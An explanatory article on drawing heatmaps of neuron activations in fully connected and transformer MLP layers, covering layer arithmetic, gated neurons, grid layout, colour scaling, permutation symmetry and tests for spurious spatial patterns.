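# Heatmaps of neuron activations in fully connected layers, and what single neurons can mean

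## Neurons, activations and fully connected layers

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each thing the image might show. It consists of layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron outputs a single number, its activation. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, and the layer's activations form a flat list called the activation vector. To make an activation heatmap, a programmer arranges this list in a rectangular grid and colours each cell according to one neuron's activation.

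### The arithmetic of one layer

The whole layer fits in one formula:

h = φ(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs and h is the activation vector. W is a matrix of weights with one row for each neuron and one column for each input. The list b holds one number per neuron, its bias, and φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while x and h change from one example to the next.

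A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a neuron with three inputs, weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.6, and a bias of −0.1. On the input (0, 0.5, 1) it computes

0.8 × 0 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3

This sum is the neuron's pre-activation. It is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the activation is 0.3. Swapping the last two inputs would make the sum −0.2 and the activation 0. A sum of −20 would also have given 0, so a zero in the activation vector doesn't show how far below zero the sum fell.

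Without φ, two stacked layers could compute only what one layer can, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ multiplies out to a single matrix and a single bias.

### A digit classifier

A small network that classifies handwritten digits makes a convenient example. The beginner tutorial of TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning library, builds one for MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, each 28 by 28 pixels. The code rescales the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and lays the 28 rows of pixels end to end, which gives 784 inputs. A fully connected layer of 128 ReLU neurons follows, and then a second fully connected layer with 10 outputs, one for each digit:

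h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), with 128 entries

z = W₂h + b₂, with 10 entries

The entries of z are raw scores, or logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. The first layer has 100,480 weights and biases and the second has 1,290. After five passes through the training images, the tutorial's network classifies about 98% of the test images correctly. (The tutorial also puts a dropout step between the two layers, which sets a random fifth of the activations to zero during training. It does nothing once training is over, so it doesn't affect a heatmap of the finished network.)

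A heatmap of this network's hidden layer shows the 128 activations in h. Only one matrix, W₂, lies between them and the scores, so the effect of each activation is easy to work out. Each hidden neuron has a column of ten weights in W₂, and it adds its activation times that column to the ten scores. If a neuron's weight to the digit 7 is 0.5 and its activation is 2, it adds 1 to the score for 7. If its activation is 0, it adds nothing to any score.

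### Why the list has no shape of its own

Many image networks also contain convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one activation at each position from the patch underneath. The activations from one filter, together called a channel, therefore form a grid that lines up with the image, unlike those of a fully connected layer. In the lecture slides *Looking at activations*, Fleuret gives this as the reason people can display convolutional activations directly as images.

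The slides include an example from Yosinski and colleagues (2015). Channel 151 in the fifth convolutional layer of their network outputs a 13 by 13 grid of activations. When they stretched that grid to the size of the photograph, the high values fell on the faces of people and animals, although the network's training data had no category for faces. The position of a high value shows where in the photograph the filter responded to something face-like.

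A hidden neuron in the digit classifier has a weight for each of the 784 pixels and returns one number for the whole image, so it has no grid of activations. The formula also doesn't record which pixels are neighbours. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, and scrambled the columns of W₁ to match, h would be exactly the same. The layer produces a list of 128 numbers in an arbitrary order, and if a heatmap shows them as a rectangle of 8 by 16 cells, whoever drew it chose that shape.

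### The same layers inside a language model

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and much of the argument about single neurons concerns them. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a fixed vector for the token, and each layer then adds the outputs of two blocks to it. The first is an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens. The second is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately.

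The MLP block is the fully connected part, and in its older form it has the same build as the digit classifier. A first matrix takes the residual stream to a longer list, typically four times as long. The nonlinearity acts on that list, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original length. The neurons are the units in the middle. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write out the block's output as a sum over neurons, which in the notation used above is

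output = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + b

Each w here is a neuron's output vector. The neuron multiplies this fixed vector by its activation, which varies with the text, and adds the result to the residual stream. The vector corresponds to the column of ten weights in the digit classifier, except that its entries are not scores for anything in particular.

Each sum includes many of these vectors. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 ReLU neurons in each MLP block. A typical input gave 10% to 50% of a block's neurons a nonzero activation. So even in this fairly small model, hundreds of neurons contribute to a block's output for a single token.

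A language model's MLP block runs once per token, so a ten-token sentence yields ten activation vectors in every layer, and a heatmap's caption has to identify the token and layer shown. It also matters where in the block the numbers come from. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, separate the activations, taken before the second matrix, from the block's output, taken after it, and point out that earlier comparisons of neurons with other units had used the output. Each entry of the output mixes contributions from every neuron in the block, so the cells in a heatmap of the output do not represent individual neurons.

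### Gated neurons and negative activations

Most recent language models have replaced the simple neuron with a gated one. Shazeer, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), proposed several versions, and the one called SwiGLU caught on: *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. A SwiGLU neuron has two rows of incoming weights instead of one. Each row gives a weighted sum of the inputs, and the activation is a product:

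activation = SiLU(gate sum) × up sum

SiLU(z) is z multiplied by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is close to ReLU for large positive or negative inputs, but dips slightly below zero for moderately negative ones, reaching a minimum of about −0.28. The names "gate" and "up" come from the block's two input matrices, the gate projection and the up projection. The matrix that holds the output vectors is called the down projection.

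If the gate sum is 2, SiLU gives about 1.76. The activation is then about 5.3 for an up sum of 3 and about −5.3 for an up sum of −3. The neuron is equally active in both cases, but it adds its output vector to the residual stream in the first and subtracts it in the second. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe this behaviour and a weaker effect that occurs when the gate sum is slightly negative. At a gate sum of −1, for example, SiLU gives about −0.27, which flips the sign of the activation, so an up sum of 3 produces about −0.8.

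Reversing the signs of both a SwiGLU neuron's up weights and its output vector leaves its contribution to the layer's output unchanged but flips the sign of its activation. Whether a particular neuron appears red or blue in a heatmap therefore depends on chance in training. The difference between positive and negative activations is meaningful within one neuron, but two neurons that are both blue on the same input may have nothing in common.

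Treating every activation at or below zero as "off" is safe with ReLU but leads to mistakes with gated neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings: prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and prompts about who wrote the Gospel of John. This neuron's activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. Someone who looked only at large positive activations would miss it. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, addresses this by treating each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate "pole" with its own function.

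Small negative values can matter too. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) studies models with smooth nonlinearities such as SiLU, which let a slightly negative pre-activation through instead of cutting it to zero. When the researchers zeroed only the negative pre-activations of a small, specially chosen set of neurons, the models became much worse at grammar tests. Doing the same to many more neurons outside that set left grammar largely intact. The result concerns a sparse group of neurons, so it doesn't show that weak negative values are important everywhere, but it does show that they can't be dismissed as a side effect of training.

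### Three pictures that look similar

People often confuse activation heatmaps with three other kinds of picture that are also rectangles of coloured cells, often in the same colour scales.

| Picture | What one cell stands for | Cells in the digit example | Changes with the input? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation heatmap | One hidden neuron's activation | 128 | Yes |
| Saliency map | How strongly a score depends on one pixel | 784 | Yes |
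| Image of incoming weights | The weight from one pixel to one chosen neuron | 784 | No |
| Attention map | How much one token draws on another | None, as the network has no attention | Yes |

A saliency map lies over the input. In its simplest form it shows, for every pixel, how fast the score for a chosen digit would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For the digit classifier this has a short formula. The sensitivity of the score for digit k to pixel j is the sum, over all hidden neurons with a positive activation, of

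(weight from pixel j to the neuron) × (weight from the neuron to digit k)

Neurons with zero activation add nothing to the sum, because a tiny change in a pixel leaves them at zero. The map adds up the contributions of the remaining neurons, so a single neuron's activation can't be recovered from it.

The image of incoming weights shows a single neuron. It is made by reshaping the 784 entries of that neuron's row of W₁ into a 28 by 28 grid. Ink raises the neuron's pre-activation where the weights are positive and lowers it where they are negative. The image depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input digit. Its layout is meaningful because each weight belongs to a pixel with a known position, which is true only for neurons connected directly to the pixels. The ten output units in the example receive hidden activations, so arranging their weights in a rectangle is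 as arbitrary as arranging h in one.

An attention map comes from the attention block, the other half of a transformer layer. The block contains several heads, each of which computes a table with one row and one column per token. The entries in a row are positive, add up to one, and give the proportions in which that token takes in information from itself and other tokens. The map is easier to read than a heatmap of neurons because each row and column is labelled with a particular word in the text. However, Elhage and colleagues found heads whose patterns are misleading unless the reader also knows what a head in an earlier layer has done.

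An activation heatmap has neither pixels nor words along its edges, so a reader has to work out which of its colours, positions and patterns reflect something about the layer and which come only from the way it was drawn.

A single neuron might stand for a concept a person can name, or concepts might exist only as patterns over many neurons, in which case one neuron alone would mean little. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues reported limited success in finding neurons in language models that made sense individually. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in a current model have one main role, which a short description can capture. Later that month, inneratom-ai objected in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that part of their evidence came from a single model, and that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their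 predictions nearly unchanged.

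## Drawing a flat layer as a rectangular heatmap

A heatmap of the digit classifier's hidden layer shows its 128 activations as 128 coloured cells. Drawing it takes only a few lines of code, but choosing the settings takes more care, because the same activation vector can look very different depending on how the programmer scales the numbers and which colours they pick.

### From a list to a grid

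The first step is to run the network on an input and save the activation vector. In PyTorch, a library for neural networks, programmers usually save the vector with a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer produces its output. Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023) built TorchLens, a package that saves hidden-layer activations from any PyTorch model without changes to the model and checks that the saved numbers are right.

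In a SwiGLU layer, the list to save is the input to the down projection. The gate projection's output has the same length and would produce an equally plausible heatmap, but its cells would show only the gate sums.

The next step is to choose the numbers of rows and columns, r and c, so that their product is at least the number of neurons. People usually look for two factors of similar size. The digit classifier's 128 neurons fit an 8 by 16 grid, and the 4,096 neurons in each MLP block that Geva and colleagues studied fit a 64 by 64 grid. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per block, which fill 112 rows of 128.

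Neuron i, counting from zero, then goes to

row = floor(i / c), column = i mod c

where floor means rounding down and mod gives the remainder after division. The neurons fill the top row from left to right, then the second row, and so on, an arrangement known as row-major order. In the 8 by 16 grid, neuron 37 lands in row 2, column 5, because 37 = 2 × 16 + 5. TensorLayer, a deep-learning library, has a function for pasting many images into one that uses the same two operations.

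A cell's neuron number is its row times c, plus its column. The cell at row 70, column 40 of the Llama grid is neuron 70 × 128 + 40 = 9,000. This only works if the reader knows the convention used to draw the grid. MATLAB fills grids column by column, which would put neuron 37 of the digit classifier in row 5, column 4. Matplotlib, the standard Python plotting library, has one common function that draws row 0 at the top and another that draws it at the bottom. A quick way to check is to set one entry of the list to a huge value and see which cell lights up.

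Some layers don't divide neatly into rows and columns. For example, 127 is prime, so 127 neurons exactly fill only a single row or a single column. Digideep, a reinforcement-learning toolkit, has a tiling function that makes the two sides as nearly equal as possible and leaves some cells empty. It rounds the square root of the number of tiles up to get the number of rows, then uses just enough columns to fit all the tiles. For 128 neurons this gives 12 rows of 11 with four empty cells, and neuron 37 moves to row 3, column 4.

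Empty cells need a colour that isn't on the scale. TensorLayer's function starts with a canvas of zeros, so any unused slot stays black. In a heatmap of ReLU neurons, padding of that kind would look exactly like a group of inactive neurons. The following Python code marks the padding as missing instead, and Matplotlib then leaves those cells blank:

```python
cells = np.full(rows * cols, np.nan)
cells[:len(h)] = h
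plt.imshow(cells.reshape(rows, cols),
           vmin=low, vmax=high, interpolation="nearest")
```

The last setting turns off smoothing. Plotting software often blends adjacent cells when it resizes a picture, which here would mix the activations of unrelated neurons and show values that no neuron has.

### Many inputs at once

The rectangle shows a single input. Another common picture shows many inputs as a matrix, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron, without folding the layer. For the digit classifier, a hundred test digits would produce a 100 by 128 matrix. If the programmer sorts the rows to group the 7s together, a neuron that responds mainly to 7s appears as a column with one bright stretch. For a language model, the rows can be the tokens of a sentence, in reading order.

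The matrix is better for comparing inputs, because a neuron's activations all lie in one column. With rectangles, the viewer has to find the same cell in several pictures. But a screen 3,840 pixels wide can't show a matrix with 14,336 columns, so people draw only some of the neurons, and the picture depends on how they choose them. For example, if they keep the neurons that vary most between inputs, the picture makes the layer seem more responsive than it is.

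Some methods don't show individual neurons. In the course slides *Visualizing CNNs*, Selvaraju treats the 4,096 activations of an image network's last hidden layer as the coordinates of a point. The layer represents images similarly when their points are close together, and a technique such as t-SNE can reduce the points to two dimensions for plotting. Each dot in the plot represents a whole image, so the plot doesn't show what any one neuron did.

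### Setting the scale

Before colouring a cell, the software converts the activation h into a position t on the colour scale:

t = (h − low) / (high − low)

A value of 0 gets the colour at one end of the scale, and 1 gets the colour at the other. Anything outside that range gets the nearest end colour. The simplest choice is to set low and high to the smallest and largest activations in the current vector, and most plotting software does this by default. Every picture then uses the full range of colours, but the same colour can stand for different activations in different pictures. If activations run from 0 to 8 on one digit and from 0 to 2 on another, an activation of 2 is a quarter of the way up the scale in the first picture and at the top in the second. A weak response by the whole layer can therefore look as vivid as a strong one.

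Using one pair of limits for the whole layer solves this. The programmer runs a large set of inputs, finds the range of all the activations, and uses that range for every heatmap. A single extreme value can stretch the range so far that all the other values look the same, so programmers often set the upper limit at, say, the 99th percentile and give the top 1% the same colour.

Shared limits still cause trouble when neurons differ greatly in size. Suppose neuron A is always large and barely changes, while neuron B is small but rises twentyfold on one of four inputs:

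| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation of A | 40 | 39 | 38 | 40 |
| Activation of B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| A on a shared scale from 0 to 40 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| B on a shared scale from 0 to 40 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| A from its own minimum to its own maximum | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B from its own minimum to its own maximum | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
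| A divided by its own maximum | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| B divided by its own maximum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

On the shared scale, B's jump covers less than 5% of the colour range, so most viewers would think B does nothing. Scaling each neuron from its own minimum to its own maximum makes the jump obvious, but it also makes A's drift from 40 to 38 look just as large. Dividing each neuron by its maximum without subtracting the minimum works better here. It keeps zero at zero and preserves ratios, so B's change stands out and A looks nearly constant. Taking the square root of t on the shared scale also helps. It raises B from 0.05 to 0.22 on the third input and needs no statistics for each neuron.

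Scaling neurons separately makes sense, at least when comparing them with each other. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times as large without changing the function the network computes. SwiGLU neurons can be rescaled the same way through their up weights. So A's larger activation doesn't show that A matters more to the output than B. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector removes this ambiguity, since the two changes cancel.

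Code written for convolutional layers often scales each channel separately, which can fail when copied to a fully connected layer. The notebook *visualizing activations of mobilenet with tensorflow js* has an option that rescales each channel using the lowest and highest values in its grid. Deep Learning Tutorials has a tiling function that, by default, rescales every tile to between 0 and 1. A fully connected neuron has only one value per input, so its lowest and highest values are the same. If a programmer gave the tiling function a one-pixel tile for each neuron, every cell would be zero. Scaling each neuron separately requires its values on other inputs for comparison.

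#### Z-scores and group means

A z-score also relies on reference inputs. It subtracts the neuron's mean activation over those inputs and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies:

z = (h − mean) / standard deviation

The colour now shows how unusual an activation is for that neuron. In the table, A's z-scores run from about −1.5 to 0.9 and B's from about −0.7 to 1.7, so the two neurons appear to vary about equally, much as they do with minimum-to-maximum scaling.

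Z-scores also give rarely active neurons higher values when they do activate. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, and another outputs 1 on only one input in a thousand. When both output 1, the first has a z-score of 1 and the second a z-score of about 32. That's useful for finding rare responses, but it makes differences between the other cells hard to see unless the colour scale has an upper limit. An output of zero also no longer has a fixed colour, because its z-score is −1 for the first neuron and about −0.03 for the second.

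When the inputs fall into groups, subtracting an average over the groups can bring out the differences between them. For the digit classifier, the programmer first averages each neuron's activations over all the 0s, then over all the 1s, and so on, which gives ten means per neuron. They then average those ten means and subtract the result from each. A neuron with a mean of 5.5 on 7s and 5 on every other digit ends up with 0.45 for the 7s and −0.05 for the rest. Averaging the group means, instead of all the images together, keeps large groups from dominating. (MNIST's test set contains 1,135 ones but only 892 fives.)

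This difference is in the units of the activation, unlike a z-score. If the neuron's weight to the digit 7 is 0.5, an extra 0.45 of activation adds 0.225 to the score for 7. A programmer can also subtract the mean of an image's own group to show how one handwritten 7 differs from the other 7s.

### Choosing the colours

ReLU activations are never negative, so they suit a sequential colour scale, which gets steadily lighter or darker from one end to the other. Plain greys work, and so does Matplotlib's default, viridis, which runs from dark purple through green to light yellow.

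Activations that can be negative, such as those of SwiGLU neurons, need a diverging colour scale, which has a strong colour at each end and a pale one in the middle, often blue, white and red. White should fall on zero, but most software puts it halfway between the scale's limits, which are the lowest and highest activations by default. If a layer's activations range from −2 to 8, white falls on 3, so a neuron with an activation of 3 looks neutral and an inactive neuron looks blue. Setting the limits to −8 and 8 puts white on zero.

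Symmetrical limits can hide the negative values of neurons with a plain SiLU nonlinearity. These values never go below about −0.28, so on a scale from −6 to 6 they use less than 5% of the blue half and look white. The grammar experiments in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* suggest that such values can matter, so a second picture with much narrower limits may be worth drawing.

Rainbow scales are a poor choice for either kind of activation because they don't get steadily lighter. Yellow and cyan are bright, while blue and red are dark. Readers see sharp boundaries where the hue changes, even if the numbers change smoothly, and miss real differences within a broad band of green. Crameri, Shephard and Heron made this case in *The Misuse of Colour in Science Communication* (2020), and added that people with colour-vision deficiencies often can't read such scales. In a neuron heatmap,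 where values don't vary smoothly between adjacent cells, the false boundaries make neurons with almost the same activation seem to belong to different classes.

Later evidence is less one-sided. In *Rainbows Revisited* (2021), Reda and Szafir showed people coloured maps of random data and asked them to judge which maps came from the same underlying source. People did better with scales that pass through many colours with distinct names, including rainbows, and there was no sign that these scales made them see false features. But the task was to compare whole patterns. A scale with a clear order from dark to light is still safer for judging which of two cells has the higher activation, which people using a neuron heatmap often want to know.

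*Preliminary Research*, an early survey of neural-network software, describes a program called QwikNet whose colour scale lacked such an order. QwikNet coloured weights in seven steps from red, for strongly negative, to magenta, for strongly positive. The survey criticises the scale because nobody could guess the values in between without memorising the legend, and recommends greys instead. Red and magenta are also close on the colour wheel, so the most negative and most positive weights looked rather alike.

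Even with a good colour scale, people can read values from a heatmap only roughly. In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked the ways a chart can represent a number by how accurately people read them. They put position along a common axis first and shading and colour saturation last, although their experiments tested only position, length and angle. The same grey also looks lighter beside a dark cell than beside a light one, and in a fully connected layer, a cell's neighbours depend on the order in which the neurons are listed. If the actual values matter, 128 bars sorted by height fit easily on a page and are much easier to read. For 14,336 neurons, an interactive heatmap that shows the number and activation of the neuron under the cursor is more practical.

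### From Hinton diagrams to current tools

The best-known early pictures of this kind show weights. A Hinton diagram, named after Geoffrey Hinton, has one square per weight, white if positive and black if negative. The square's area is proportional to the weight's magnitude, so a weight four times as large gets a square twice as wide. People judge areas less accurately than lengths, as *Preliminary Research* points out, but the sign is hard to mistake.

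Wejchert and Tesauro, in *Neural Network Visualization*, a 1989 paper from IBM, traced Hinton diagrams to a 1986 book by Rumelhart and McClelland and objected that their layout has little to do with how the network is connected. They proposed the bond diagram, which draws the network itself, with circles for units and triangles for weights. A triangle's length shows the size of the weight, and its colour shows the sign, red for positive and blue for negative. They animated these diagrams during training and saw that, in a network learning to recognise symmetrical patterns, the signs of the weights into the hidden units settled early and later training mostly adjusted their sizes. The pictures also helped them find errors in their code. Their networks were very small, with six inputs and two hidden units in the one for symmetry, and they left networks with thousands of units for later work.

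Craven and Shavlik (1992) surveyed these techniques in *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*. They also described their own work on "knowledge-based" networks, in which a set of roughly correct rules determines the connections and starting weights. Pictures of these networks are easier to interpret because the units correspond to parts of the rules.

*Learning Latent Causal Structures with a Redundant Input Neural Network* (Young, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) describes an artificial system with 16 inputs and 16 outputs, wired so that a small heatmap of the outputs each node affects would form a recognisable pattern. This let the researchers look for those patterns in the weights of networks trained on the system's data. The shapes in their heatmaps mean something because the researchers planned them, which doesn't happen when a fully connected layer is trained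 in the ordinary way.

Showing activations took longer to become common. Of the programs that *Preliminary Research* reviewed, only EasyNN displayed them, as small bar graphs inside each unit. These graphs work for a handful of units but not for thousands.

The Deep Visualization Toolbox, free software that Yosinski, Clune and colleagues released with *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), handled far larger networks. It shows every layer of an image network while the network processes pictures from a webcam. The toolbox draws the 256 channels of the fifth convolutional layer, which contains the face detector, as separate grey images in a 16 by 16 grid, in row-major order. The researchers called this arrangement arbitrary.

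They also plotted the network's two fully connected hidden layers, fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 neurons each. Their paper doesn't give the layout for these layers and notes only that the order of the units is irrelevant. Tiling each layer like the channels, with one cell per neuron, would produce a 64 by 64 square.

The fully connected plots were still informative because the input was live video. When the camera showed none of the 1,000 kinds of object the network had learned to recognise, webcam noise alone changed the output probabilities markedly, and fc6 and fc7 were similarly sensitive. The convolutional detectors for things like faces and text were much steadier. A viewer can notice this flicker without knowing what any cell stands for, as long as each neuron keeps its cell and the colour scale stays fixed. If the software reset the colour scale's limits for every frame, a change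 in the largest activation would make the whole picture flicker.

The original code last changed in January 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms' *DeepVis Toolbox* page. An extended version by Poznanski, in *Deep Visualization Toolbox*, added a choice of colour maps and two displays that summarise many inputs. One is a histogram of a channel's activations over a whole dataset, which helps spot channels that are never active. The other is a matrix of correlations between channels in a layer.

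ActiVis, which Kahng, Andrews, Kalro and Chau developed with Facebook and presented in 2017, uses the matrix of inputs by neurons. A row can represent one input or the average over a group, such as all the examples of one class. Grouping keeps the matrix short even when the dataset has millions of examples. However, a neuron that responds moderately to every member of a group can have the same average as one that responds strongly to a few.

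Current software tends to separate recording activations from plotting them. TorchLens draws a diagram of the model's operations and saves the activations, but the user decides how to plot them. Tools for exploring language models often show one neuron at a time by colouring each token of a text according to the neuron's activation on it. This displays one column of the inputs-by-neurons matrix along the text, so the position of each coloured cell is simply the token's place in the text.

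## What position in the heatmap means

A cell's position in a folded heatmap depends on the neuron's number and the width of the grid. In an ordinary fully connected layer, neither is related to what the neuron does.

### Why the order is arbitrary

With both layers on one line, the digit classifier's scores are

z = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Let P be a permutation matrix, a square matrix of zeros with a single 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying a list by P reorders its entries. Multiplying by the transpose, Pᵀ, puts them back, so PᵀP changes nothing. Now replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Each neuron moves to a new place in the list and takes its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights with it. The scores become

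W₂Pᵀφ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂

= W₂Pᵀφ(P(W₁x + b₁)) + b₂

= W₂PᵀPφ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

= W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

which is where they started. The step from the second line to the third works because φ acts on each entry separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it. (Most other ways of mixing the neurons, such as rotations, fail at this step.) Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give essentially this proof. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) has a shorter one: the layer's effect on the output is a sum with one term per neuron, and the order of addition doesn't matter. The argument also covers SwiGLU neurons, as long as both rows of incoming weights move together.

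The 128 neurons can be ordered in 128! ways (128 × 127 × … × 1), or about 4 × 10²¹⁵, and the network gives each image the same scores in every order. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that these counts multiply across hidden layers. Ainsworth and colleagues put the total for three layers of 512 neurons at about 10³⁴⁹⁸.

Ordinary training is equally likely to produce any of these orders. The random starting weights are as likely to come in one order as another, and if someone reordered the neurons at the start, training would produce the same network with its neurons reordered. The neuron at position 37 could just as well have been at position 90. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the starting weights determine which neuron ends up with which role.

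Even when the order of the neurons is fixed, the width of the grid determines which cells touch. In a grid 16 cells wide, the cells for neurons 37 and 53 touch, in rows 2 and 3 of column 5. In a grid 32 cells wide, both are in row 1, at columns 5 and 21, with 15 cells between them. A vertical stripe filling column 5 of the narrower grid would split into two stripes in the wider one.

### The line-up test

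Random arrangements still contain many blobs and stripes that catch the eye. Suppose a quarter of the 128 neurons are bright. An 8 by 16 grid has 232 pairs of cells that share an edge, and in a random arrangement both cells will be bright in about 14 of those pairs. Some of these bright pairs will join into larger shapes that look deliberate.

Statisticians check for this with a line-up. The programmer makes 19 copies of the heatmap, shuffles the cells of each copy at random, and mixes the original in with them. Someone who hasn't seen the original then tries to pick it out. All 20 pictures contain the same 128 colours and differ only in their arrangement, so a guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being right. If two out of three people working separately choose the original, luck is a poor explanation, because guessing would produce that result less than 1% of the time.

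With an ordinary fully connected layer, people should do no better than guessing. If they consistently do better, something in the code or the architecture treats neurons differently based on their index, and the programmer should find out what it is.

The test can also be done numerically, by measuring how close together the active cells are. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, did this for a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images. They laid out 384 units from its attention blocks on a 16 by 24 grid and found the 16 most active units for each of 20 kinds of object. In the ordinarily trained network, these units were on average 10.60 cells apart, compared with an expected 10.62 for randomly chosen units.

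Blurring a heatmap before testing it for clustering inflates the result. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) mapped how strongly each unit of an ordinary language model preferred verbs to nouns. They measured clustering with Moran's I, which is near zero for a random arrangement and approaches 1 when neighbouring cells are very similar. The map scored 0.11, but the same model scored 0.60 when they first averaged each unit's activation with those of its neighbours to imitate the coarse resolution of a brain scanner. Neighbouring cells in a blurred heatmap are averages over many of the same units, so they look alike even if the units themselves have nothing in common.

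### Matching neurons between two networks

If a programmer trains the digit classifier twice from different random starting weights, the same cell in the two heatmaps shows two unrelated neurons. To compare the heatmaps, the programmer first has to work out which neurons in the two networks correspond.

Ainsworth and colleagues tried three methods of reordering B's neurons to match A's. The most direct is to run both networks on the same inputs and match each neuron in B to a different one in A so that the total squared difference between their activations is as small as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. The second method compares weights and needs no data. In a deep network, reordering one layer also rearranges the weights going into the next, so the algorithm improves the order one layer at a time until nothing changes, usually within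 seconds or minutes. The third method searches for the order by training, which takes much longer and works slightly better.

To test a match, they mixed the weights of A and the reordered B in various proportions. Without reordering, the mixtures performed much worse than either network. After reordering by any of the three methods, mixtures of two MNIST networks performed as well as the originals, and for two of the methods the mixtures had a lower error on test images than either original. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching removed 67% of the error that mixing added. Matching failed on networks with narrow layers.

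A programmer can draw matched neurons in the same cell of each heatmap. But the matching algorithm gives every neuron a partner, even if no good one exists. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used 100 million tokens of text to compare every pair of neurons across five small language models that differed only in their random initialization. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. In models like these, a cell-by-cell comparison would mostly pair neurons that do different things. It therefore makes sense to report how well each pair's activations correlate and leave the weakly correlated pairs blank.

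Neurons don't need to be matched between snapshots of a single network during training, because each neuron keeps its number. A neuron's role can still change, although *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that over 80% of the neurons with counterparts in other models still had them at later stages of training.

Designers can also make neuron numbers meaningful across runs by building differences between the neurons into the layer. One way is to fix some of each neuron's weights at random values that stay the same in every run. Bürgin and colleagues showed that this works only if the differences matter for the data the layer receives. For example, a neuron may lack a connection to one pixel, but if nearby pixels predict that pixel's brightness, the neuron can still fill the same roles as any other. When the method works, each number has the same role in every run, but neurons with similar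 roles still aren't placed next to each other.

### Sorting rows and columns

The simplest way to make position informative is to sort the neurons by their activations. In a clustered heatmap, where each row is an input and each column is a neuron, the software measures how similar each pair of columns is, for example by correlation. It joins the two most similar columns into a group and keeps joining neurons and groups until only one group is left. The joins form a tree, called a dendrogram, and the software draws the columns in the order of its branches. It can sort the rows in the same way. A bright block then shows a set of neurons that respond to the same inputs.

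Even in a clustered heatmap, position is only partly meaningful. The software can draw the two branches at each join in either order, so a tree of 128 neurons allows 2¹²⁷ orders. Two neurons next to each other at the border between groups may therefore be very different. The tree drawn along the edge of the heatmap shows which neighbours are similar.

Clustering also makes blocks out of noise, because it puts columns that happen to match side by side. For the line-up, the programmer therefore has to shuffle each neuron's activations among the inputs, separately for every neuron, before clustering and drawing them. Nineteen pictures made this way show how much structure the method produces by itself. Another check is to work out the column order from half of the inputs and draw the heatmap with the other half, where only the real blocks stay clear.

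If the programmer folds a sorted list of neurons into a grid 16 cells wide, vertical neighbours are 16 places apart in the sorted order, so closeness means less vertically than horizontally. To make closeness meaningful in every direction, the programmer has to place the neurons in two dimensions from the start.

### Topographic activation maps

In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022), Krug, Ratul and colleagues took the idea of such a layout from brain research, where scientists draw electrical activity as coloured regions on an outline of the head. They tested the layout on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, the same number as in the TensorFlow tutorial's hidden layer.

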